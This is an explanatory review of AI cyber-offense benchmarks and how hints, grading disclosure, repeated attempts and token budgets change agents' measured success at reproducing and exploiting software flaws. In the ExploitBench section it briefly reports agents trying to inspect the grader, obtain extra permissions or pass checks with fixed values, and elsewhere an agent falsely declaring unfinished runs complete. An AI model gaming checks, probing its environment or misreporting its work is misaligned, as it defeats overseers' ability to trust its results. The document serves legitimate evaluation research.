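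Guidance raised the final success rate for four of eight models, lowered it for three and made no difference to one. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 7.5% to 15%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15%. Each model had one attempt and each task was worth 2.5 percentage points, so most of these changes came from only one or two tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave two of the models three attempts under four different scaffolds, guidance helped in six of the eight combinations and hurt in none. However, guided agents had five steps per question and unguided agents had 15 steps per task, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the extra information on tasks with more than three questions, where guided agents also had more steps.

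Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang made a simpler comparison in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is publicly known but that some users have not yet patched. GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 such flaws when it had the public description and 7% when it did not. Even with the descriptions, none of the eight weaker, open-source models in the study exploited any of the flaws, as García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues point out in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026).

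### CyberGym's four levels

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects. The flaws are mostly memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the program before the repair but not after it, and the grader checks this by running the input on both versions. Success shows that the agent has reproduced the flaw, which is an earlier and usually easier stage than a working attack, so CyberGym's percentages do not measure exploit success.

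| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The vulnerable source code |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw |
| 2 | Also a record of the crash, with the functions and line numbers involved |
| 3 | Also the patch and the repaired source code |

Level 1 is the standard test. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words and usually give the flaw's type, cause and approximate location, so they combine a mechanism-level hint with a location hint.

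Wang and colleagues compared the levels using GPT-4.1 in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. The agent reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% (141 of the 1,507) when given the description. The crash record and the patch raised success well above 9.4%.

Part of the gain from level 0 to level 1 probably comes from telling the agent which flaw the evaluators want. A large program can contain several flaws, but the agent gets credit only for a crash that the chosen patch prevents. At level 0, it may find a different flaw, even an unreported one, and score nothing. Agents can find such flaws without descriptions. When Wang and colleagues ran them this way on the latest versions of 431 projects, they found 25 previously unknown flaws. The level 0 score therefore understates how often an agent can find some flaw in a program.

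GPT-4.1's memory of the flaws from training may also have contributed. On the 142 flaws published after its training data ended, the description raised the number of successes from five to eight, a gain of about two percentage points, compared with about six points on older flaws. The larger gain on older flaws would be consistent with the description helping the model recall what it had read, but three extra successes on the newer flaws are too few to show this. Wang and colleagues tested four models at level 1 and found no statistically significant difference between flaws from before and after the models' training cutoffs.

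More information also gives an agent more to read. At level 1, the agent ran an average of 30 simple file searches per task, and about eight failed. With the crash record, it ran 22 and six failed. With the patch and a second copy of the source code, it ran 27 and ten failed. The patch still helped overall, but the agent apparently spent some of its budget navigating the additional files.

García-Carrasco and colleagues used level 1 to test small open models that run on a single graphics card. They avoided levels 2 and 3 because the crash record and the patch reveal parts of the solution. On ten CyberGym tasks, the best configurations succeeded in 21 of 30 runs. In almost every run that the researchers examined, including failed ones, the agent named the vulnerable function and had the right idea about the flaw. In the failed runs, it did not find an input that triggered the crash. A more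 exact location would probably not have made many of these runs succeed. The description often pointed to the function, so the agents deserve only limited credit for finding it.

### AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) extended the design from single programs to live websites and whole networks. The web track has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, which the agent attacks from outside. The network track has eight simulated company networks containing 156 internal machines. The agent starts at an entry point and tries to take over as many machines as it can.

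| Level | Web track | Network track |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The website's address | The addresses of the entry points |
| 1 | Also the pages that contain flaws | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of flaw on each page | Also known weaknesses and other hints, such as where to find leaked passwords |

On the web track, the grader checks that an attack had a specified effect and used the right page. On the network track, it looks for a marker file that the agent must leave on each captured machine. The instructions at every level explain the required effects and the marker files. EVMbench added information about grading as its last step, but agents in this benchmark had most of that information from the start, so it cannot account for much of the gain.

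Liu and colleagues tested six models, each in a scaffold such as Codex or Claude Code, and ran each task three times per level. The scores below are percentages averaged over the three runs.

| Model | Web 0 | Web 1 | Web 2 | Network 0 | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
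| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

On websites, naming the vulnerable pages produced nearly all of the benefit. It raised every model's score, by an average of 8.9 percentage points, and doubled GPT-5.5's. Adding the type of flaw raised scores by only another 1.1 points on average, and two models did slightly worse with it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the exception, gaining about six points from each step.

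The page names helped because agents often failed to reach the right page. Liu and colleagues found that agents tended to stay on a site's more obvious pages. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. The list of pages also showed how many flaws the evaluators would count, and which ones. Agents without the list sometimes found real flaws that were not in the answer key, including a previously unknown one in the AI image-generation program ComfyUI, but received no credit for them.

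Telling the agent the type of flaw probably helped less because the instructions already listed the types and the effect each had to produce. An agent on the right page could work through that list. GPT-5.5 still failed on two-thirds of the flaws when it knew both the page and the type, so much of the difficulty lay in making the attack work.

Inside the networks, the map did not help on average. The average score per run fell by 0.9 points, and only GPT-5.5 and Kimi-2.6 improved, each by less than one point. If a machine counts as captured when at least one of the three runs captured it, the average change was zero. Naming the weaknesses then raised the average score per run by 9.1 points. GPT-5.5 rose from 32.5% to 46.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly tripled its score. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which Opus refused to continue, so its figures are less reliable than the others.

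A map shows how machines are connected but not which ones are worth attacking. Only 43 of the 156 machines are on an intended attack route, and the rest are decoys or supporting services. According to Liu and colleagues, agents wasted many steps on machines with no usable weakness. The list of weaknesses showed agents which machines to try, much as the list of pages showed them where to look on the websites.

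Maps may still help. Every agent that had the list of weaknesses also had the map, and a route through the network may become useful once an agent knows what to target. The last level also combines several kinds of help, such as where a password is stored and which program has a published flaw, and the results do not show how much each contributed.

### CyberBinGym

Software companies usually release fixes as compiled programs, which people cannot easily read. An attacker can compare the old and new versions to work out what the company fixed, then attack customers who have not updated. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a harder test, measures whether agents can do the same. Its 100 tasks come from 53 open-source projects, and the standard version gives the agent the vulnerable and patched programs without source code or a description of the flaw.

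The benchmark scores flaw recovery and exploitation separately. An agent recovers the flaw if it produces an input that crashes the vulnerable program but not the patched one. It gets credit for an exploit if it attacks a separate copy of the vulnerable program and retrieves a secret. Wijayadi and colleagues also checked the run records to reject secrets that agents had obtained by other means. Codex with GPT-5.6 recovered 88% of the flaws and exploited 20% of the programs. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 scored 85% and 6%, and Kimi Code with Kimi K3 scored 64% and 0%.

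The researchers then varied the information on smaller sets of tasks:

| Information added | Agent | Tasks | Flaw recovered | Exploit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the flaw | Codex | 50 | 90% → 86% | 24% → 20% |
| Description of the flaw | Kimi Code | 50 | 64% → 70% | 0% → 2% |
| Patched program | Codex | 20 | 55% → 90% | 10% → 25% |

The changes in exploit success are small in absolute terms. With descriptions, Codex exploited 10 programs instead of 12, and Kimi Code exploited one instead of none. These results are not evidence that descriptions do harm, but they rule out the kind of improvement GPT-4 showed in 2024. With the patched program, Codex's count rose from two to five. Some of that rise may be luck, since Codex succeeded in only 11.7% of attempts on average when the researchers ran 20 tasks three times. The increase in recovered flaws, from 11 to 18 of the 20,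 is more convincing.

Codex had little need for a description because it recovered 45 of the 50 flaws without one. The agents in this comparison also appear to have had the patched program in both conditions, as in the standard test. If so, the comparison measures how much a description helps an agent that can already see what the repair changed. An agent with only the vulnerable program might benefit much more.

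A description can also point to a flaw that is hard to exploit. CyberBinGym gives credit for an exploit even if the agent used a different flaw from the patched one. Codex exploited 20 programs in the main test but had recovered the patched flaw in only 18 of them. In four of its successful runs, Codex decided that the patched flaw would not give it enough control, then found another that did. A description of the patched flaw would not have pointed Codex to the other one.

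An agent can compare the patched program with the unpatched one to find where the flaw is. It can also check its work by running an input on both, since an input that crashes both programs has not triggered the repaired flaw. A written description cannot provide that check, so the gain from the patched program comes partly from better feedback and partly from more information about the flaw.

The records of successful runs suggest that agents used the patches. In 17 of the 26 successful exploits in the main test, differences between the versions led the agent directly to the flaw it exploited. In seven others, they influenced where the agent searched, and in two the connection was unclear. However, GPT-5.6 assigned these labels, and it was also the model behind most of the successful attacks. The analysis also leaves out failed runs, in which a patch might have misled the agent.

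### Why the value of information varies

A description of the flaw can help one agent much more than another, depending on where each fails without it. In the AgentXploit test, the description helped a great deal because most unaided failures came from not finding the flaw. Codex in CyberBinGym usually found the flaw but could not turn the crash into control of the program, so a hint would have to help with that step to raise its exploit success much further.

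Agents also differ in how well they act on the same facts. When Liu and colleagues named the weaknesses inside their networks, the two highest-scoring models gained 14 and 20 percentage points, while the other four gained between four and seven. Even with this information, agents needed a working attack, and often a route through other machines, to take over a machine. But stronger models do not always gain the most. On the websites, Kimi-2.6, the weakest model, gained about nine points from the page names, while Claude Opus 4.7 gained only six.

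Some hints save an agent work without changing its score, because it would have found the flaw later anyway. With descriptions, Codex's average run in CyberBinGym was 13% shorter, though it succeeded slightly less often and cost about 4% more. The savings can be much larger on a single task. Kimi Code failed one task after 10.7 hours and $56.30 of computing without a description, but produced a working exploit in 2.6 hours for $9.39 when it had one. Under a tight budget, such savings would raise scores, so the measured value of a hint depends partly on when the evaluators stop the run.

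These results make it risky to assume that a hint will produce the same gain on another benchmark. Knowing a flaw's location may help an agent a lot on a large website but very little in a small program that it can read in full. For the same reason, a benchmark's levels are not equal steps on a scale. Level 1 also differs between benchmarks, giving the cause and approximate location of a flaw in CyberGym but a list of pages or a map in AgentCyberRange.

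### Benchmarks with fixed or partial hints

CyberChainBench also controls what agents are told, but the information depends on the task. For detection, Huang and colleagues gave agents a contract's address and a point in the blockchain's history. For exploitation, they added the type of flaw and the function that contains it. For patching, they also supplied the transactions from the original attack and a tool for tracing them.

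Huang and colleagues deliberately included hints in the exploit task because they wanted to measure how well agents build attacks. They argue that making agents find the flaw again would mix two abilities, and the results support separating them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on detection, at 37.5% and 37.2%. When both agents were given the type and location of the flaw, GPT-5.5 earned 43.7% of the exploit credit and Gemini earned 20.2%. A combined test would have made it harder to see why Gemini fell behind.

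This design leaves CyberChainBench without an unaided exploit score, so the published results don't show how far its scores would fall without the hints. The hints were probably valuable, since even GPT-5.5 identified both the type and the function in well under half of the cases when tested on detection. But the location did not always point directly to the attack, because Huang and colleagues define the vulnerable function as the place where a repair belongs, and an attack may begin somewhere else.

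BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark with 40 tasks based on flaws that earned their finders a reward, varies how much information the agent gets in its detection task. The settings range from finding a flaw with no information about it to showing that a specific known flaw can be exploited, given its details. They cover both the search for unreported flaws and attacks on public ones, which are different threats and need separate scores. CyberChainBench could similarly measure the value of its own hints by rerunning the same exploit cases without the type and function.

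## Telling the agent what counts as success

A gain from grading-level hints is harder to interpret than a gain from hints about the program under attack, because some of the grading information may have belonged in the original instructions. Peng and colleagues report that GPT-5.2's exploit score rose from 76.4% to 95.8% when EVMbench added grading-level hints to mechanism-level ones. Either the original instructions were incomplete and the earlier score was too low, or the extra hints made the tasks easier.

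### Four kinds of information

The term "grading-level hint" can cover several kinds of information. Suppose a student has to write a program that finds the median, or middle value, of a list of numbers, and hidden tests decide whether the program passes. The teacher could add any of the following:

| Kind of information | Example |
|---|---|
| A clear statement of the task | If the list has two middle values, return their average |
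| The pass condition | The program must pass all 20 hidden tests, each within one second |
| Part of the solution | Sort the list first |
| A way to pass without doing the task | The correct answer in every hidden test is 7 |

A clear statement of the task would be useful even if nobody graded the work, whereas the pass condition matters only because there is a test. Suppose an agent has to write a program that finds the median of a list, and the test always expects the answer 7. Advice to sort the list first would help under any fair grader. Knowing that the answer is always 7 helps only with this one, and a program that always prints 7 would pass but be useless to anyone who needed a median.

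One fact can belong to more than one kind. If the teacher reveals that the hidden tests include an empty list, the student learns both part of the pass condition and a case that many programs get wrong. Similarly, telling an agent that it must empty a particular contract states the goal and also reveals that the contract can be emptied. Without that information, the agent might stop after a partial attack or spend its time on a different contract.

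EVMbench's grading-level hints could have contained any of the first three kinds. The fourth kind is less likely because OpenAI had checked its graders for loopholes.

### Two explanations for a higher score

The first explanation is that the original instructions left out something the agent needed to know. For example, the student might reasonably return the lower of the two middle values and fail half the tests. Once the teacher explains that the tests expect the average of the two, the student changes one line and passes. The student could find medians all along, so the first score understated the student's ability.

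The second explanation is that the hint narrowed the search. Suppose the instructions are complete, but the student's program mishandles negative numbers. The teacher mentions that the failed tests all contain negative numbers, and the student quickly finds the mistake. In this case the first score fairly measures what the student could do alone, and the second measures performance on an easier task.

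*Ambig-SWE* (2025), a study of incomplete instructions in software engineering, counts a task as underspecified if the missing information would prevent an expert from solving it. An expert could not know which median convention the teacher had in mind, but could find the bug with negative numbers.

Evaluators could use several checks to tell the explanations apart:

| Check | If the task was underspecified | If the hint narrowed the search |
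|---|---|---|
| Ask experts what the original instructions require | They can't tell, or they disagree | They agree |
| Read the failed runs without the hint | Many contain finished work that the grader did not count | Most contain mistakes or unfinished work |
| Regrade those runs, accepting any reasonable interpretation | The score rises toward the aided score | The score stays low |
| Replace the hint with a clearer goal that reveals nothing about the solution | Most of the gain remains | Most of the gain disappears |

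Both explanations can be partly right. If regrading recovers half of the gain, for instance, unclear instructions probably account for about half of it. Evaluators should also regrade the aided runs with a second grader that checks for the same result in a different way. A much lower score from the second grader would suggest that the agent had learned to satisfy the first one without doing the task.

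### How far unclear instructions can lower a score

Unclear instructions can make a capable agent look almost incapable. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 ordinary computing tasks, such as setting file permissions or transcribing audio, and made parts of the instructions vague or removed them. The grader still checked for the original task. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary in one version, and in another the agent got the file with no indication of what to produce. Five models worked in four scaffolds, with three runs for each combination.

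| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Succeeded at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Restrictions vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row is the clearest example of measurement error. Agents finished the task as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule that the instructions no longer mentioned. Breaking an unstated rule was easy because the environments contained tools that agents were not supposed to use. The scores therefore don't show how often ordinary benchmarks have this problem, but they do show that a hidden requirement can reduce a score to zero without any change in the agent's ability to do the task.

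Unclear instructions can also change which model looks best. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth when results were averaged over the six incomplete versions. A test with an unclear goal may partly measure how well a model guesses what the evaluators want.

Agents with a vague goal used about 19% more tokens than agents with complete instructions but finished far fewer tasks. A clearer goal can therefore shorten a run without giving away any of the solution. This means evaluators can't conclude from shorter runs alone that a hint narrowed the search.

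An agent that recognizes the problem could ask for clarification. In AM-Bench nobody answered such questions, but Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by assuming that agents that asked would then do as well as they did with complete instructions. Success with a missing goal would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. This is still less than half the rate with complete instructions, mainly because most agents did not ask. Evaluators have even more reason to check their instructions beforehand if the agent has no way to ask.

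Some missing details matter more than others. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks, found that when agents lacked details of the expected output, they often produced work that was correct under some interpretation but did not fully meet the user's needs. It scores each piece of information on how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. A task is most clearly underspecified when it leaves out a critical detail that agents can't guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) varied the instructions for managing computer systems while keeping the correct action fixed, and found that an unclear target was the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. Exploit tests can create a similar problem when they give credit for only one of several real flaws.

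### Hidden requirements in coding benchmarks

These studies made instructions unclear on purpose, but widely used benchmarks have had the same fault by accident. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark because the audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3, but the faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark.

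In one problem, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention. A model can solve the problem but fail the tests because it gave the function another name. Revealing the name would help the model very little in solving the problem, so any gain would mostly correct an earlier score that was too low.

Another description covers only one of the three faults that the hidden tests check. Models often fixed that fault and failed because of the other two. Telling a model about all three would give it more work but would probably raise its score, so a higher score after a hint doesn't prove that the task became easier.

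Training data can also provide the missing information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one problem, the tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly request, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's later release notes. If the training data contains the answers, a model can have the equivalent of a grading-level hint in a supposedly unaided test.

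OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its 731 tasks were broken. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reviewers distinguished reasonable ambiguity, which a programmer can often resolve by studying the surrounding code, from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. This distinction is close to the expert test in Ambig-SWE.

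The broken tasks could raise a model's score as well as lower it. Some had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

### Exploit benchmarks that reveal the grading

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives agents more detail about grading than most tests do. Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Agents received the patch for each flaw, so they did not have to find the flaw themselves. The benchmark divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, and the task instructions list the ones that apply.

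Agents could submit work to the grader as often as they liked. The grader returned only a record of which capabilities they had demonstrated, with no explanation of failures. The effect of such feedback during a run is a separate question from the effect of knowing the grading rules in advance.

The list of capabilities sets the pass condition and also gives the agent an outline of a solution, because it names the intermediate stages that a human exploit developer would normally work through. Every agent in ExploitBench received the list, so the results can't be used to estimate how much it helped.

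Knowing the grading rules was not enough to solve hard tasks. Claude Mythos Preview reached the highest capability on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main test, while the other eight models reached it on none. All nine models had the same information about grading, so that information can't explain the difference between them. GPT-5.5 later reached the highest capability on one flaw when it worked in Codex. These results are from May 2026, and newer models may do much better.

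Revealing the rules does not have to make cheating easier. Lee and Brumley's grader changes the details of its checks each time and requires success in three rounds, so an answer that works only under one set of conditions fails. Their audit of the main test found 429 submissions that relied on fixed values, and none received credit for doing so. It also found a few attempts to inspect the grader or obtain extra permissions, which the environment blocked. With a weaker grader, the same disclosure might have raised scores by helping agents cheat.

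AgentXploit-Bench reveals the objective in only one of its three modes:

| Mode | What the agent receives | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis-only | The source code | Find the flaw |
| End-to-end | The source code and a running copy of the program | Find the flaw and exploit it |
| Exploit-only | The running program, a description of the flaw, the objective and the proof required | Exploit the known flaw |

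AgentXploit's success rate was 28.7 points higher in exploit-only mode than in end-to-end mode, but this gain does not isolate the effect of revealing the objective. The exploit-only instructions clearly state the task and give the pass condition, but they also provide a large part of the solution by describing the flaw. The published example names the faulty function and outlines the method.

Liang and colleagues argue that evaluators who want to measure discovery should hide the vulnerable function and the proof that the grader expects, since revealing them would turn the task into one with a known answer. This is a good reason to hide the function, but hiding what the grader counts has a drawback. In their tests, the AgentXploit system found eight additional flaws that earned no credit because they were not the intended targets. A fourth mode could hide the flaw but state the objective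 and the required proof in general terms. This would show how much of the 28.7 points came from knowing the goal.

Revealing a pass condition also helps only if the description is accurate. In Liang and colleagues' example, the instructions tell the agent to save its proof in one file, but the published grading criteria require a different filename. The mismatch may be only an error in the paper, since the system succeeded on most tasks in that mode. If the real grader had the same mismatch, an agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

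### How a target affects persistence

A pass condition can also affect how long an agent keeps trying. Park and Gleason originally required a profit of $10,000 in their tests on price-manipulation thefts. The agent often estimated how much it could make, decided that $10,000 was out of reach and gave up, even when the real attacker had caused more than $1 million in damage. When they lowered the requirement to $100, the same agent pursued the same strategies for longer and succeeded more often.

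Park and Gleason conclude that some of the earlier failures came from poor estimates of profit rather than an inability to carry out the attack. They do not report how many attacks succeeded under each requirement, so the size of the effect is unknown. Lowering the requirement also changed the grading, because an attack that made $500 would fail under the original requirement and pass under the lower one. Some of the improvement could have come from counting smaller profits, even if the agent had behaved the same way.

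A cleaner experiment would give some agents a $100 target and others a $10,000 target, then score every run against both amounts. If the agents with the $100 target exceeded $10,000 more often than the others, the target must have changed their behavior.

The lower target mainly removed a reason for the agent to quit. Neither explanation fits this case well, because the original goal was already clear and the lower target revealed nothing about how to carry out an attack. Whether the original failures count as a lack of ability depends on what the evaluators want to measure. Judging whether an attack is worth pursuing is part of an attacker's job, but a person could overcome the agent's bad judgment just by telling it to continue.

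OpenAI thinks EVMbench agents do best in exploit mode partly because the goal of draining the funds is explicit. That fits the same pattern, but the modes also use different flaws and graders. A better comparison would vary the instructions within detect mode, where agents sometimes stopped after finding one flaw. The instructions could clarify the task by asking for every serious flaw, but saying that there are exactly four would reveal part of the answer.

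Agents in other tests also stopped before they had succeeded. In Liang and colleagues' end-to-end test, Codex ended 92 of 216 runs by wrongly declaring that it had finished. It still had some of its token budget in 88 of those runs, and the median unused share across all 92 was 42%. The instructions did not state the specific conditions for success, which may have made it harder for Codex to recognize that its work was incomplete.

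Liang and colleagues then told Codex to continue until it succeeded or ran out of budget, and gave it four times as many tokens. Success rose from 38.4% to 45.8%. They changed the instruction and the budget together, so the effect of each is unknown. A larger budget alone would probably have done little for the runs that ended early, since Codex had not used up its original budget in those runs.

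Encouragement can also lower scores. Lee and Brumley ran a second version of ExploitBench in which the scaffold reminded agents to submit work, use their remaining steps well and continue if they stopped early. With reminders, GPT-5.5 reached the middle tier of capabilities on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Gemini also had about three times as many runs cut short by technical failures, so the reminders may not have caused the whole decline. Claude Mythos Preview reached the highest capability on 16 flaws instead of 18, which could be chance.

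### Which explanation fits EVMbench

OpenAI's description of exploit mode makes it harder to attribute EVMbench's gain from grading-level hints to an unclear task. If agents already knew they had to drain the funds, stating that goal more clearly should have helped little. The hints probably gave more specific details, such as which balances the grader checked or how much an attack had to take.

Those details could still have been missing requirements. Some exploit tasks contain several flaws and require more than one successful attack for full credit. An agent might drain some of the funds, reasonably believe that it had finished, and lose the remaining points. A hint that more money counted toward the score would correct that misunderstanding. But if the hint identified the contract that held the money, it would also show the agent where to look for another attack.

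The hints probably did some of both, but the published scores don't reveal the proportion. The wording of the hints and the records of the runs in which GPT-5.2 had only mechanism-level hints would help to estimate it. If OpenAI kept the agent's transactions, it could replay them to look for successful attacks that earned no credit, without running the model again.

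## Repeated attempts, larger budgets and feedback

Hints change what an agent knows when a run begins. Its score also depends on how many runs it gets, how long each run can last, and whether it learns of a failed attempt in time to try something else. Peng and colleagues gave each agent one run per task and no feedback, mainly because runs are expensive.

A single run can miss an ability that the agent has. The agent may choose a poor line of attack that it would not choose in another run. It may reach its token limit while still making progress, or submit unfinished work that it has wrongly assessed as complete.

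### Success at k

Language models generate text partly at random, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can go very differently. Success at k, also written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Success at 1 is the success rate of a single run.

Suppose evaluators run an agent n times on a task and c of the runs succeed. To estimate success at k, they consider every possible group of k runs and calculate the share of groups that contain at least one success. Mark Chen and colleagues proposed the usual formula in 2021 for models that write code:

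success at k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. If fewer than k runs failed, C(n − c, k) is zero and the estimate is 100%.

With one success in three runs, the formula gives these estimates:

| k | Possible groups | Groups with no success | Success at k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 − 2/3 = 33.3% |
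| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 − 1/3 = 66.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0/1 = 100% |

The estimate is 100% because the only possible group of three runs includes the one that succeeded. Three new runs could still all fail. An estimate for a single task is very rough, so evaluators average results over many tasks.

A simpler method is to put the observed success rate of one third in place of p in 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one run succeeds and k is the number of attempts. For two attempts, this gives 55.6%, compared with 66.7% from Chen and colleagues' formula. The simpler method's estimates are too low on average, while the errors in Chen and colleagues' formula average out to zero over many repetitions of a test.

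### Three runs per task in CyberBinGym

Wijayadi and colleagues used this approach on 20 tasks from CyberBinGym, in which agents attack compiled programs. They ran Codex three times on each task:

| k | Flaw recovered | Exploit success | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% | 11.7% | $35.53 |
| 2 | 83.3% | 20.0% | $71.06 |
| 3 | 90.0% | 25.0% | $106.59 |

Three attempts more than doubled the exploit score without any change to the model, the tasks or the information.

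The three exploit percentages imply that Codex exploited two programs twice, three programs once and 15 programs never. A rate of 11.7% over 60 runs is seven successes, and 25% of 20 tasks is five tasks with at least one success. Codex could also have reached those two figures by exploiting one program three times and four programs once, but its score at k = 2 would then have been 18.3%. The actual score was 20%, which matches two tasks at 100% and three at 66.7%.

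If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, success at 3 would have been about 31%:

1 − (1 − 0.117)³ ≈ 0.31

The measured 25% is lower because some tasks had more than one success, but the difference is only about one task. Even if all 20 tasks were equally hard, seven successes scattered at random over 60 runs would fall on five or fewer tasks about one time in eight. The results for recovering the flaw also suggest that the tasks differ in difficulty. Codex recovered nine of the flaws in all three runs and two in none, and its success at 3 was 90%, compared with the 97% that equally hard tasks would give.

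When successes cluster on certain tasks, it is risky to predict the results of many attempts from one. If all tasks were equally hard, a single-run success rate of 11.7% would imply a 71% chance of success within ten attempts. The true figure could be far lower if Codex can't solve most of the 15 unsolved tasks however many times it tries. Three runs per task are too few to settle this, because the formula needs at least ten runs per task to estimate success within ten attempts.

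Extra attempts also become less productive. Each round of 20 runs cost about $711. On average, the first round exploited 2.33 programs, the second added 1.67 and the third added one. The cost of each newly exploited program therefore rose from about $305 to $426 and then $711.

Extra attempts may also explain part, but probably not all, of the difference between results on SCONE-bench, where agents had eight runs per contract, and Peng and colleagues' single-run test on 22 recent thefts. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 65% of the recently robbed contracts in SCONE-bench. Its single-run rate could have been as low as 12% if the contracts were equally hard, or as high as 65% if it always succeeded on the contracts it could exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none of the 22 cases in the single-run test. Even with a 12% chance per case, an agent would succeed in two or three of them on average and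 would have only about a 6% chance of succeeding in none.

### Larger token budgets

More attempts do not help much if every run ends too early. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a test of longer runs that it conducted with the security company Irregular. They gave agents 10 to 50 times the usual budgets on their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, AISI's scaffold condensed the record of earlier steps so that long runs could continue.

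Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have counted these tasks as beyond the agents' ability. This figure depends on how many runs AISI made, because an agent that needed more than 10 million tokens to solve a task in one run might have solved it with fewer in another. AISI acknowledges that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

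Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rates AISI measured by about the same number of percentage points, so equal gains require increasingly larger budgets. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a twentyfold increase, and another gain of the same size would require a billion tokens. At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but the total grows quickly with many tasks and several runs of each.

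Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget, this cost is high because almost every run fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker, but it may be too small to reveal the hardest tasks an agent can solve.

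A fixed token limit affects hard tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve a task with the time a skilled person would need. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the two rose together. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A limit of 2.5 million tokens may therefore be more than enough for a one-minute task but far too low for a one-hour task.

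The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget also affects estimates of how quickly AI is improving. AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models on its cyber tasks, the estimated horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Testing newer models with a limit that was adequate for last year's models can therefore miss much of the progress since then.

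*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a June 2026 paper by AISI researchers, extends the comparison to other subjects. In its main experiment, six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without. The table gives the average score gain when the researchers raised the budget from the usual level to the largest they tested.

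| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
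| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

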